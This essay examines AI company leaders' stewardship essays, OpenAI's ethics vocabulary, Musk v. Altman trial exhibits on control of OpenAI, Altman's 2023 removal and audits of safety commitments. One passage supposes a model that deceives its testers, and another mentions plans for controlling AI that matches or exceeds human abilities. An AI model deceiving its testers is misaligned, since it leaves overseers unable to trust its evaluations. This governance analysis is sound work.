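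Amodei's concessions are mostly about his own numbers. He guessed that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, and said he was open to the "(perhaps absurd-sounding)" idea of 1,000 years. Barkett notes that these figures did not come from a model. Barkett accepts that Amodei made a real effort to list what intelligence cannot speed up, such as experiments on living cells, but thinks the list mainly makes the optimism look carefully worked out.

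This kind of reading risks treating every qualification as a trick. To avoid this, Barkett proposes a test in which a genuine concession should narrow the claims that follow it, introduce real alternatives or survive to the end of the essay. Amodei does better on that test than Barkett allows. In his chapter on governance, Amodei says he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy in the way it will favour health, and calls democracy's triumph "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett nevertheless reads "eternal 1991", Amodei's label for a world where democracies keep the upper hand, as a claim that AGI will make their victory permanent. Amodei presented that world as the optimistic outcome of a strategy he expected to be very difficult.

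Barkett argues that both men make their companies seem indispensable without describing them as businesses. One way is to use a "we" that could mean either humanity or the company. Altman wrote that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into chips that run AI. Anyone can feel included in that "we", although very few people did the work and even fewer own the result. However, Barkett discusses this sentence as an example of inevitability, and gives no separate quotation from Altman for indispensability.

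In Amodei's case, Barkett cites restraint, saying that the essay names Anthropic only twice, the second time in a passing mention of a democracy project's "collaborations with Anthropic". Amodei names the company at least four times. Barkett also says that neither essay mentions the commercial dynamics of AGI, but Amodei refers to market forces. These mistakes are small, but they matter because the method depends on close reading. Barkett's broader point is better supported. Neither leader spends time on a future in which other institutions run AGI development, or in which it moves at a very different pace.

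### Why two rivals might write alike

Barkett's most ambitious claim is that the essays by OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders share a structure partly because the companies share a position. Both work at the technical frontier, stress safety, court policymakers and say that the stakes are civilisational. He infers this because the essays are alike even though the companies compete, which gives each a reason to sound different. He allows that imitation, coordination and market pressure may explain some of the likeness, but doubts that they explain all of it.

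Imitation is plausible, since Amodei published second and had worked at OpenAI. He probably didn't base most of such a long essay on one published only weeks earlier, though he could have borrowed some of the framing. Barkett also weakens his own premise by conceding that companies in a young field can gain by telling the same story, because it makes the whole field more credible. If so, rivalry gives them less reason to differ than his argument requires.

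Another possibility, which Barkett does not discuss, is that companies seeking money from the same funds have reason to make similar promises, whatever else they disagree about. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler noticed that Altman's essay appeared while OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion, and wondered whether Altman had written it to help close the round. This was speculation, and Siegler also suggested that Altman might simply have had some spare time.

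Barkett answers financial explanations in general by arguing that an AI leader's essay on AGI does more than serve an interest the leader already has. It also helps create the role of authorised steward, which gives whoever holds it new interests. That may be right, but it is hard to think of evidence that would distinguish an essay that creates the role from one that merely promotes it.

Genre is probably the best rival explanation for the four moves. Amodei said he was sketching what the world might look like "if everything goes right", and anyone doing that will write something optimistic that treats the risks as secondary. Barkett chose two essays of the same genre to make the comparison fair, but any feature of the genre will therefore appear in both. He himself cites earlier work on a long tradition of presenting digital technology as historical necessity. One could look for the four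 moves in a hopeful essay about AI by someone who has no company, or in one about solar power by the head of a solar company. If those essays made the same moves, a position at the AGI frontier would explain little.

Amodei's later writing also fits poorly with the idea that his position compels him to write about utopia. In January 2026 he published a sequel that set out the dangers in detail, to jar people into a public debate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was still at the frontier and still needed investors. He still insisted he was optimistic that humanity would get through the transition. The sequel may well contain some of the same moves, but Barkett analysed only the two essays from 2024.

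Close reading also cannot show whether anyone believes these essays. Barkett treats them as attempts to establish a picture of the future and leaves the question of whether they succeed to studies of readers. At least one reader, Siegler, was unpersuaded and called Altman's promises grandiose and vague. Surveys could better measure how many others were unpersuaded.

### Counting OpenAI's words

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, analyzed 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025, consisting of 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications that mention ethics. They grouped related words, such as "safe", "safety" and "safely", into 75 concepts and counted each concept by year. They also used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the passages about ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

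Selected counts from the website articles show the pattern:

| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Benefiting humanity | 0 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 10 |

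The main finding is that OpenAI talks to the public about safety and risk but hardly ever about ethics. Only 16 of the 424 articles contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those contained it only once. The article that contained it most often announced a new compliance chief, and every use referred to a job title he had held at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 of its research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 mentioned ethics in the main text.

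Wilfley and colleagues checked 180 of OpenAI's research publications and found some form of the word in 31, or about 17%, compared with under 4% of the website articles. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. OpenAI's choice of words therefore seems to depend on its audience and collaborators, not only on what it believes.

The word counts in the table can also be misleading. "Policy" was common in 2017 because in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The word rarely referred to government until later. The counts are also totals, not shares of all the words OpenAI published, so part of the jump after 2022 may be due to the company publishing more.

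Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary". Their counts support the first claim better than the second. OpenAI's website never used ethics terms much, with no mentions up to 2018 and the highest count in 2024. The terms' share may have fallen, but the study does not report it. Wilfley and colleagues also accuse the company of "ethics-washing", which means using talk of ethics to protect a reputation without accepting any real limits. This is an odd charge against a company that so rarely uses the word. "Safety-washing" would fit the counts better, but proving it would require comparing the company's safety talk with its conduct, which the study does not do.

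The study does establish a change in what OpenAI asks the public to judge it on. A developer that presents itself mainly as safe can claim to be a good steward without saying much about fairness. For example, a company that automates a call centre with a model that makes no dangerous mistakes has met most of what people usually mean by safety, but it may still have treated the workers unfairly. Claims about benefiting humanity, the closest of these terms to stewardship, became more common after 2022 but never passed 18 a year.

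It is not clear whether OpenAI is unusual in any of this. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people talk about AI, and one of its main examples covers 30 years of New York Times articles rather than what developers write. Barkett recommends comparing several companies in future work, as do Wilfley and colleagues. Until somebody does, the counts for OpenAI have no baseline, and Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's website might look much the same.

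### Warnings as marketing

Other critics object mainly to the leaders' warnings of catastrophe, which they suspect are a sales technique. A company that says its product might one day overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, suggests that business motives and AGI's central role in science fiction may help explain why people keep discussing it. His account of what AI systems can do is out of date, but his point about motives does not depend on it.

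Critics also suspect that the warnings prepare the way for regulatory capture. For example, if a law required six months of outside testing for every frontier model, a start-up with one model and a year's worth of money might not survive the delay. Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an October 2023 Guardian report in which an expert made this complaint.

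The best reply is that the fear did not originate with AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects warnings from people with much less to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited scientists alive, put the probability of catastrophe at 20% in 2023. In a survey the same year, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Altman also warned about AI in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, and Musk had been warning about it for years when he founded xAI.

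This reply is a strong argument against the idea that companies invented the risk, but a weaker argument that they don't exploit it. Altman co-founded OpenAI within the year, and his warning may have helped him recruit people who agreed with it. Many AI researchers work for companies or hope to, so the people surveyed were not disinterested outsiders. But if predicting doom were simply good for business, the heads of Nvidia, Amazon and Meta would also have had good reason to do it, and they have mostly played down the danger.

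The two essays from 2024 also fit poorly with the marketing theory, because both lead with benefits. Amodei explained that he had avoided talking about the upside partly because AI companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". He assumed that readers would mistake praise, rather than warnings, for advertising. But the stewardship argument depends on both danger and benefits. If AGI were harmless, nobody would need a careful company to build it, and if it offered no great benefits, a careful company would have no reason to build it. A leader can therefore benefit from a warning that he sincerely believes.

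Since leaders can be both sincere and self-interested, the most useful evidence would come from situations where the two motives lead to different behavior. One is private conversation with colleagues, when there is no investor or legislator to impress. If the warnings are marketing, they should also become stronger before funding rounds and votes on regulation, whereas a sincere leader should respond more to bad news about safety, such as a model that deceives its testers. Finally, a leader who backs a rule that costs his own company more than it costs newcomers is hard to accuse of shutting them out.

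People who have left AI companies are also a useful source of evidence, because they no longer have a product to promote. Coxon kept warning after he left Anthropic, which suggests that at least some of the fear inside the company is real, although he was a researcher, not a leader. The idea that warnings attract money may be the easiest to test directly. Researchers could show investors two versions of a company presentation, one with a warning about extinction and one without, and ask how much they would invest. If the warning made them offer less, the marketing theory would be much less convincing, though the suspicion about regulation would remain.

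## What court records and reporting show about the founders' motives

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many messages its founders sent one another, some from before the company existed. The founders weren't writing for investors or legislators, so these messages are better evidence of their motives than their essays are. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, and lawyers showed the jury emails, text messages and diary entries.

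Each side picked its exhibits to win, which can mislead readers. OpenAI's blog post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) highlights a November 2015 email in which Musk doubted the nonprofit plan and suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". But in another email that month, published in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a charity under the US tax code. Someone who read only one of these emails would be too sure of what he wanted.

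The public also knows far more about OpenAI's early years than about its competitors'. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not defendants, and nobody has published a comparable archive of their founders' messages. If OpenAI's founders seem more ambitious and more suspicious than Hassabis or Amodei, one reason may be that more of their private messages are public.

### A counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers could earn start-up-like pay. This is the first message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation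 of the released correspondence.

Altman's email to Musk contains most of the stewardship argument, six months before OpenAI had a name or anything to sell. Like Altman's public warning that February, it counts against the theory that AI companies invented the danger. But even in private, Altman had a reason to write what Musk wanted to hear, because Musk was very rich and already feared AI. By October, Altman was proposing that Musk commit $100 million.

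In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. Its mission was to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Five people would govern the project: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. When it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman wanted ordinary people to benefit from AI, but his plan left the hardest decisions to five wealthy men. His public principles of 2026 have a similar tension between wide access and central control.

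Altman also suggested waiting until the laboratory was running before he released a letter about AI regulation. He could then present it as the thinking of someone who was building AI himself. He was already considering how a call for rules would look coming from a developer, though the letter may also have been sincere. He had told Musk in May that the project would support all regulation.

Musk's fears centred on Hassabis. He liked the name "Freemind" for the new laboratory because it suggested the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. According to Fortune (2026), he said at the trial that OpenAI began with an insult from Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own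 species.

Whatever Page said, Musk's fear of Google looks genuine, because he repeated it to people who had no part in running OpenAI. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI might not catch up. Two years later he wrote much the same to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve. If Musk had made up the fear to recruit researchers, he would have had little reason to repeat it to Newell.

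The exhibits contain much less evidence that Hassabis deserved this, and some of it is gossip. In 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later sat on OpenAI's board, passed on a rumour that some of Hassabis's colleagues met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they didn't trust him. She said she had heard it from Altman, who was a competitor of Hassabis, and another friend.

In a January 2016 email, Hassabis warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not magically make it safe and was "actually very dangerous". Sutskever partly agreed when he wrote to his co-founders about a blog post Hassabis had sent. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He also thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, at least for recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup" to his email.

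OpenAI was partly open about this position. Two months later, Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, and Brockman drafted an answer. He wrote that OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology but that the world would still get the benefits, and he left out the point about recruitment.

Recruitment comes up often in these emails. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent. He wanted it to mention $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He eventually gave about $38 million. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers, Altman reported that the new staff felt fine because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

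Belief in the mission saved OpenAI a lot of money. In February 2016 Brockman listed what its competitors were offering. One researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, while OpenAI's founding team got a salary of $275,000 plus stock in Y Combinator. The founders apparently meant what they said about the mission, but they also relied on it to compete with Google for staff as a small nonprofit.

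### The 2017 negotiations over control

By mid-2017 the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought they could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion in hardware. In July, after Musk shared an article about China's AI plans, Brockman proposed moving from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018, and then to a "government project (when: ??)". OpenAI's leaders had at least considered that a state might end up running AGI.

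Musk and OpenAI's other leaders agreed in principle on a for-profit company and spent the late summer negotiating who would control it. According to the emails and Zilis's notes and messages, their positions were roughly as follows.

| | Musk | Brockman and Sutskever |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Between 50% and 60% for himself | Brockman leaned towards equal shares; their September proposal gave Musk 51.2%, and Altman and themselves about 11% each |
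| Board seats | Four for him, three for the other founders | Three for Musk, one for each of the other founders |
| Length of his control | At the start only; it would "change quickly" | A firm guarantee that power would be spread out after two to three years |
| His time | Not settled | More control only if he spent more time on the company |
| Chief executive | Said he needed the post | Questioned why Musk and Altman each wanted it |

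Musk's plan for the board would have let him keep control for longer than he said he wanted it. He expected the board to grow to about 16 people, so that his four seats would give him 25% of the votes instead of a majority. But he also wrote in his email that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his four appointees could therefore have blocked every addition and kept him at four votes out of seven, so the co-founders would have had to rely on his goodwill. He may not have noticed this, as he wrote that he was "super tired" and that in his experience a single director's vote almost never decides anything.

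On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose.

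They also wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust Altman's judgement, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their own decisions, and that this was why they hadn't pushed harder on control. They praised Altman for having done so.

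Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw. He told them to either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool paying for their start-up. In August, during the negotiations, he had already approved withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

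At the trial, Altman described a "particularly hair-raising moment" from these talks. The co-founders had asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, and Musk had said that maybe he should pass it to his children (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). This is an opponent's memory of a conversation almost nine years earlier. But Altman's testimony that Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days fits Zilis's notes from August 2017, in which the co-founders' one non-negotiable demand was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI.

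A PC Gamer writer who read all the documents thought OpenAI's leaders seemed to have a strong case only about Musk's bid for control. That seems right about his terms, but his reasons are less clear. Zilis wrote at the time that Musk wanted control to stop the company from "going squirrely", and as early as 2015 he had told Altman that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. He may have sincerely believed that AI was safest with him in charge. Brockman and Sutskever argued that a person's intentions can change as a company gets closer to AGI, so its founders should limit his power while they still can. Their argument doesn't depend on whether Musk was sincere, and it also applies to Altman, Amodei and anyone else who asks the public to trust a company because of who runs it.

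### Musk's departure

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI the previous June, had suggested using Tesla as a "cash cow" to pay for the research. Musk thought even this had only a small chance of providing a counterweight to Google.

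Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead. He wrote that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it the company should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety and give governments unbiased advice. It should also be ready to lose a race rather than destroy the world in one, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He clearly knew that the company's reputation was useful, and his list included being "perceived as" a place that provides a public good. He probably believed in the mission too, though the word "tool" allows a more cynical reading.

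Musk left the board in February. Zilis asked whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI to keep information flowing to him. He said yes, but added that he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla, and that OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he concentrated on Tesla's AI. Weakening the counterweight to Google that he had helped build makes more sense if he thought Tesla had a better chance, or wanted the counterweight to be his own, than if he only wanted someone to keep Google in check. By December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically. He wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". OpenAI blacked out Hassabis's name when it published this email, but the court exhibit includes it.

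Altman sent Musk the terms of OpenAI's planned for-profit arm in August 2018. He said he didn't expect to take any equity because he liked being "completely unconflicted". The document included a warning to investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing an open model about as capable as GPT-3, which was then more than two years old, before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). He also argued that OpenAI's model would be better aligned than a competitor's and would pose little real risk. He may have believed all of this. But companies usually present open models as a way to spread control, and Altman recommended this one partly to keep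 newcomers out.

### The removal and return of Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because, it said, he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board did not accuse him of any particular lie in that statement, and outsiders had to guess at most of the details for more than two years.

Murati, OpenAI's former CTO, described Altman's conduct in a video deposition that lawyers played at the trial. Her most serious claim was that Altman had misled her about whether a new model needed review by an internal safety board before release. She said he had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared the model to skip the review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said "not always". She also agreed that he had undermined her in her job and set executives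 against one another (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, two members of the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman, also described concerns about his truthfulness. Toner had recently co-written a paper on costly signals, which are acts that show a company's intentions because an insincere company would lose too much by copying them. Such signals would matter a great deal to a director who doubted what her chief executive told her.

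Murati's claim about the safety review is the strongest evidence against Altman because it is specific and somebody could check whether OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model. It also bears on stewardship, since a company's internal review doesn't protect people if the chief executive can bypass it by misreporting what the lawyers said. Her account is limited because she now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and because one false statement could be a misunderstanding. But several people who had worked closely with Altman made the same general complaint, and Murati made hers under penalty of perjury.

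The board reinstated Altman a few days after removing him. About 700 employees had demanded his return, and most of the staff had threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, had offered him a job and intervened on his behalf.

Musk told his co-founders in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they expected a company on track to AGI to become much more important than any individual. In 2023 the staff threatened to leave as a group, and so brought back a chief executive whom the board did not trust. Their reasons are hard to know. Some surely believed in him, and some may have worried that their shares would lose value if the company collapsed. Employees are therefore a check on a board, but not necessarily on the chief executive.

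Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Altman about his honesty in May 2026. When Molo asked whether he was an honest person, Altman said, "I believe so," then changed his answer to yes after Molo repeated the words back to him. Murati had said that Altman would tell one colleague one thing and the next "completely the opposite". Altman said he hadn't seen the testimony of former colleagues. Molo then asked whether business associates had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar, and he replied, "I have heard people say that" (Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*). These answers made him look uncomfortable, but they are weak evidence about his honesty, because an honest person might well hesitate over such a question and a practised liar would presumably just say yes.

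### What the court decided

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to award more than $100 billion in damages to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. According to PBS, OpenAI's lawyers said that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk wanted to undercut its growth to help xAI. Musk may have been trying to protect the nonprofit, help xAI, or both. Giving the damages to the nonprofit made the lawsuit look less selfish, but he would have benefited greatly from a ruling that removed the leaders of his main competitor.

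On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. The court therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to a charity, or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Musk alleged.

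The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that the jury deliberated for less than two hours after three weeks of evidence. Musk said he would appeal and complained that the judge had given a "free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep quiet about it for a few years.

The exhibits don't settle the question the court left open. OpenAI's 2015 articles of incorporation stated that it was not organised for any person's private gain, which supports Musk's case. But Musk had joined the plans for a for-profit company in 2017, and his wealth manager registered one that September. Altman also sent him the terms for the later for-profit before it was public. Musk's argument about scale is stronger. In October 2022 he learned of OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it a "bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and said that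 OpenAI had seen no other way to raise the money. He again offered Musk equity, which Musk had previously turned down. OpenAI's later restructuring took it even further from the charity Musk had funded.

Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said the trial was a reminder of how much AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures" and their rivalries. The correspondence supports her view. In 2015 Altman and Musk feared Hassabis, and two years later their co-founders feared Musk. By May 2023 Musk, who had already founded another competitor, was worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI" through OpenAI.

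### What reporters have found about Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

Journalists have tried to explain the motives of all three men, mostly by talking to people who have worked with them. The technology journalist Kevin Roose covers all three in his book *The AGI Chronicles* (2026). *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses Roose's book and interviews into short portraits.

Roose portrays Altman as a salesman who can work out what people want and give it to them, or appear to. Many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things, and wonder what he actually believes. The New Yorker's April 2026 profile also covered long-standing allegations about his honesty, and Musk's lawyers brought it up at the trial. These accounts agree with Murati's testimony, but they may not be independent of it. Few people worked closely with Altman, and a former colleague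 who distrusts him could have talked to a magazine, an author and a lawyer. Their agreement is good evidence that he has a reputation for telling different people different things, and somewhat weaker evidence that he does so.

Outsiders have to rely even more on reporting to judge Amodei's motives. The best-known private document from his company is the slide Mills described in Axios, which contains the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". It also came out in litigation, but the phrase is hard to interpret because it could have described a goal, one of several possible futures or a warning. It also matters whether a founder or a junior employee wrote it, and how long ago. The slide is a good reason to ask what Anthropic's founders once hoped for, but it is not enough evidence to settle the question.

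A long report by The Information, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), draws on investors and current and former employees to describe Amodei's behavior. While he worked at OpenAI, he often wrote memos on a computer with no network connection, then printed them for colleagues. He pushed for reviews of "information hazards" when the company still encouraged staff to share their research. Before OpenAI had begun training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach the level of AGI, and this concern helped delay a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months.

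The worry about GPT-3 was badly wrong, but it is some of the best evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere. He had no company of his own to promote, and his caution held up money that OpenAI wanted. The same report suggests that his fear was partly about Altman. He had long worried that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI, and people inside Anthropic joked that he had "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's nickname. VandeHei writes that Amodei thinks he must get there before the reckless do, and that it's unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman.

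Some of Anthropic's investors complain that Amodei rarely listens to anyone outside his inner circle, and one called him more a religious leader than a chief executive. He also seems to have little interest in making money. This is a point in his favour, but a leader who doesn't care about getting rich may still care a great deal about being in charge. Altman told Musk in 2018 that he wasn't doing this for the money, and by OpenAI's account Musk said in 2017 that he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Yet OpenAI's founders came closest to splitting up over who would be in charge.

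According to VandeHei, Amodei's hero is the physicist Leo Szilard, and Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged other physicists to keep it secret. He later drafted the letter from Einstein that led to the Manhattan Project, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. His reasoning resembles the stewardship argument, but his example is not reassuring, because by the time he fought to restrain the use of the bomb, the decision belonged to the government.

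Hassabis is the hardest of the three to judge because he has no published archive to set against that of OpenAI's founders, who for years described him to one another as a possible dictator. In VandeHei's summary, Hassabis expected scientists and global leaders to govern the laboratory that developed AI, and to show it to the public only once they had solved the big problems. This would have felt like caution to those inside the laboratory, but Musk was outside it, and a closed laboratory that owed the public nothing until it had finished could easily have looked to him like an attempt to rule the world. Hassabis never got to run that laboratory. He sold DeepMind to Google, which by this account stifled him, and he now has to compete in a race he didn't want.

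## Whether the companies have kept their safety promises

Outsiders can often check whether a company did what it promised, even though they can't know its founder's motives. If the company has kept promises that hurt its business, people have some reason to trust it with more power. A reputation for care based only on promises that were easy to keep is weak evidence of how the company would treat a model that was both dangerous and very profitable.

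### When a promise carries information

Any company can call itself careful, and any company would gain from being believed. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science article, describes the general problem that people can't credibly reveal something only they know when others can see they have a reason to lie. A costly signal can solve this problem, but only if its costs deter liars without also deterring honest people.

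Suppose one of two AI developers is more careful than the other, but outsiders can't tell which. A reputation for care would be worth $100 million a year to either one, through customers and cheaper hiring. Each considers pledging to let outside testers examine every new model for a fixed period before release. Waiting would cost the careful developer less, because it would have spent much of that time on tests anyway.

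| Pledge | Yearly cost to the careful developer | Yearly cost to the careless developer | Who gains by making and keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait one month | $15 million | $50 million | Both |
| Wait three months | $40 million | $150 million | Only the careful one |
| Wait three months during a fierce race | $120 million | $300 million | Neither |

The public learns nothing from the one-month pledge, because both developers would make it. The three-month pledge lets the public tell them apart, because the careless developer would lose more by keeping it than it would gain from a good reputation. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* applies the same reasoning to sanctions. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so its willingness to impose them shows that it cares about the dispute.

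But the careless developer could make the three-month pledge too, and secretly break it. If exposure would cost it the good name and another $50 million, cheating pays on average unless outsiders catch it more than two-thirds of the time. So a promise that nobody can check costs little to make, even if it would be expensive to keep.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They described four ways for a signal to be costly. A company can make a public promise that would be damaging to break, spend money it cannot get back, take on a continuing expense such as regular inspections, or spend money up front that it may earn back later.

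Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the report compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks when it released the model in March 2023. Imbrie and his co-authors thought this did little for OpenAI's wider reputation, because its launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among its competitors. Anthropic had held back Claude until another company released a similar chatbot. Imbrie and his co-authors took this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to forgo early customers to avoid that kind of rush.

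Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot was probably expensive, since ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot in the meantime. But Anthropic was small and may have had other reasons to wait, such as too few chips to serve millions of users. The evidence is also old, from 2022, when the company had very little revenue to protect. Amodei now argues that a careful company has the most influence when it leads.

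According to The New York Times, Altman reprimanded Toner for the report and told colleagues that it was dangerous to OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating, and that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic paper. Altman had a point about her position, because regulators and competitors could quote a director who praised another company's caution over her own company's. But his reported objection was mainly about the damage, and it doesn't show that the comparison was wrong. It also suggests that he highly valued OpenAI's reputation for safety, and companies have more reason to fake such a reputation when it is valuable.

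### What the audits measured

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The scoring counted only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

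OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, the most of any company, while Apple met four. The average company met 53%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only Google and Inflection published enough to show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

Companies did worst at showing that they protected their models' weights, or trained parameters. The average for this commitment is 17% in the study's abstract and 22.9% in its results. The averages differ because the study gives Palantir, a data analytics company, zero in one part and full marks in another. A company with a low score may still have good security that it doesn't describe because the details could help thieves. CSET also warns that costly signals can create tension between transparency and security.

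Some points were easy to get. Companies that made no audio or image models could get full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have met an indicator by doing what it would have done anyway.

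The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies twice a year and hopes that concern for their reputations will push them to raise their standards. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

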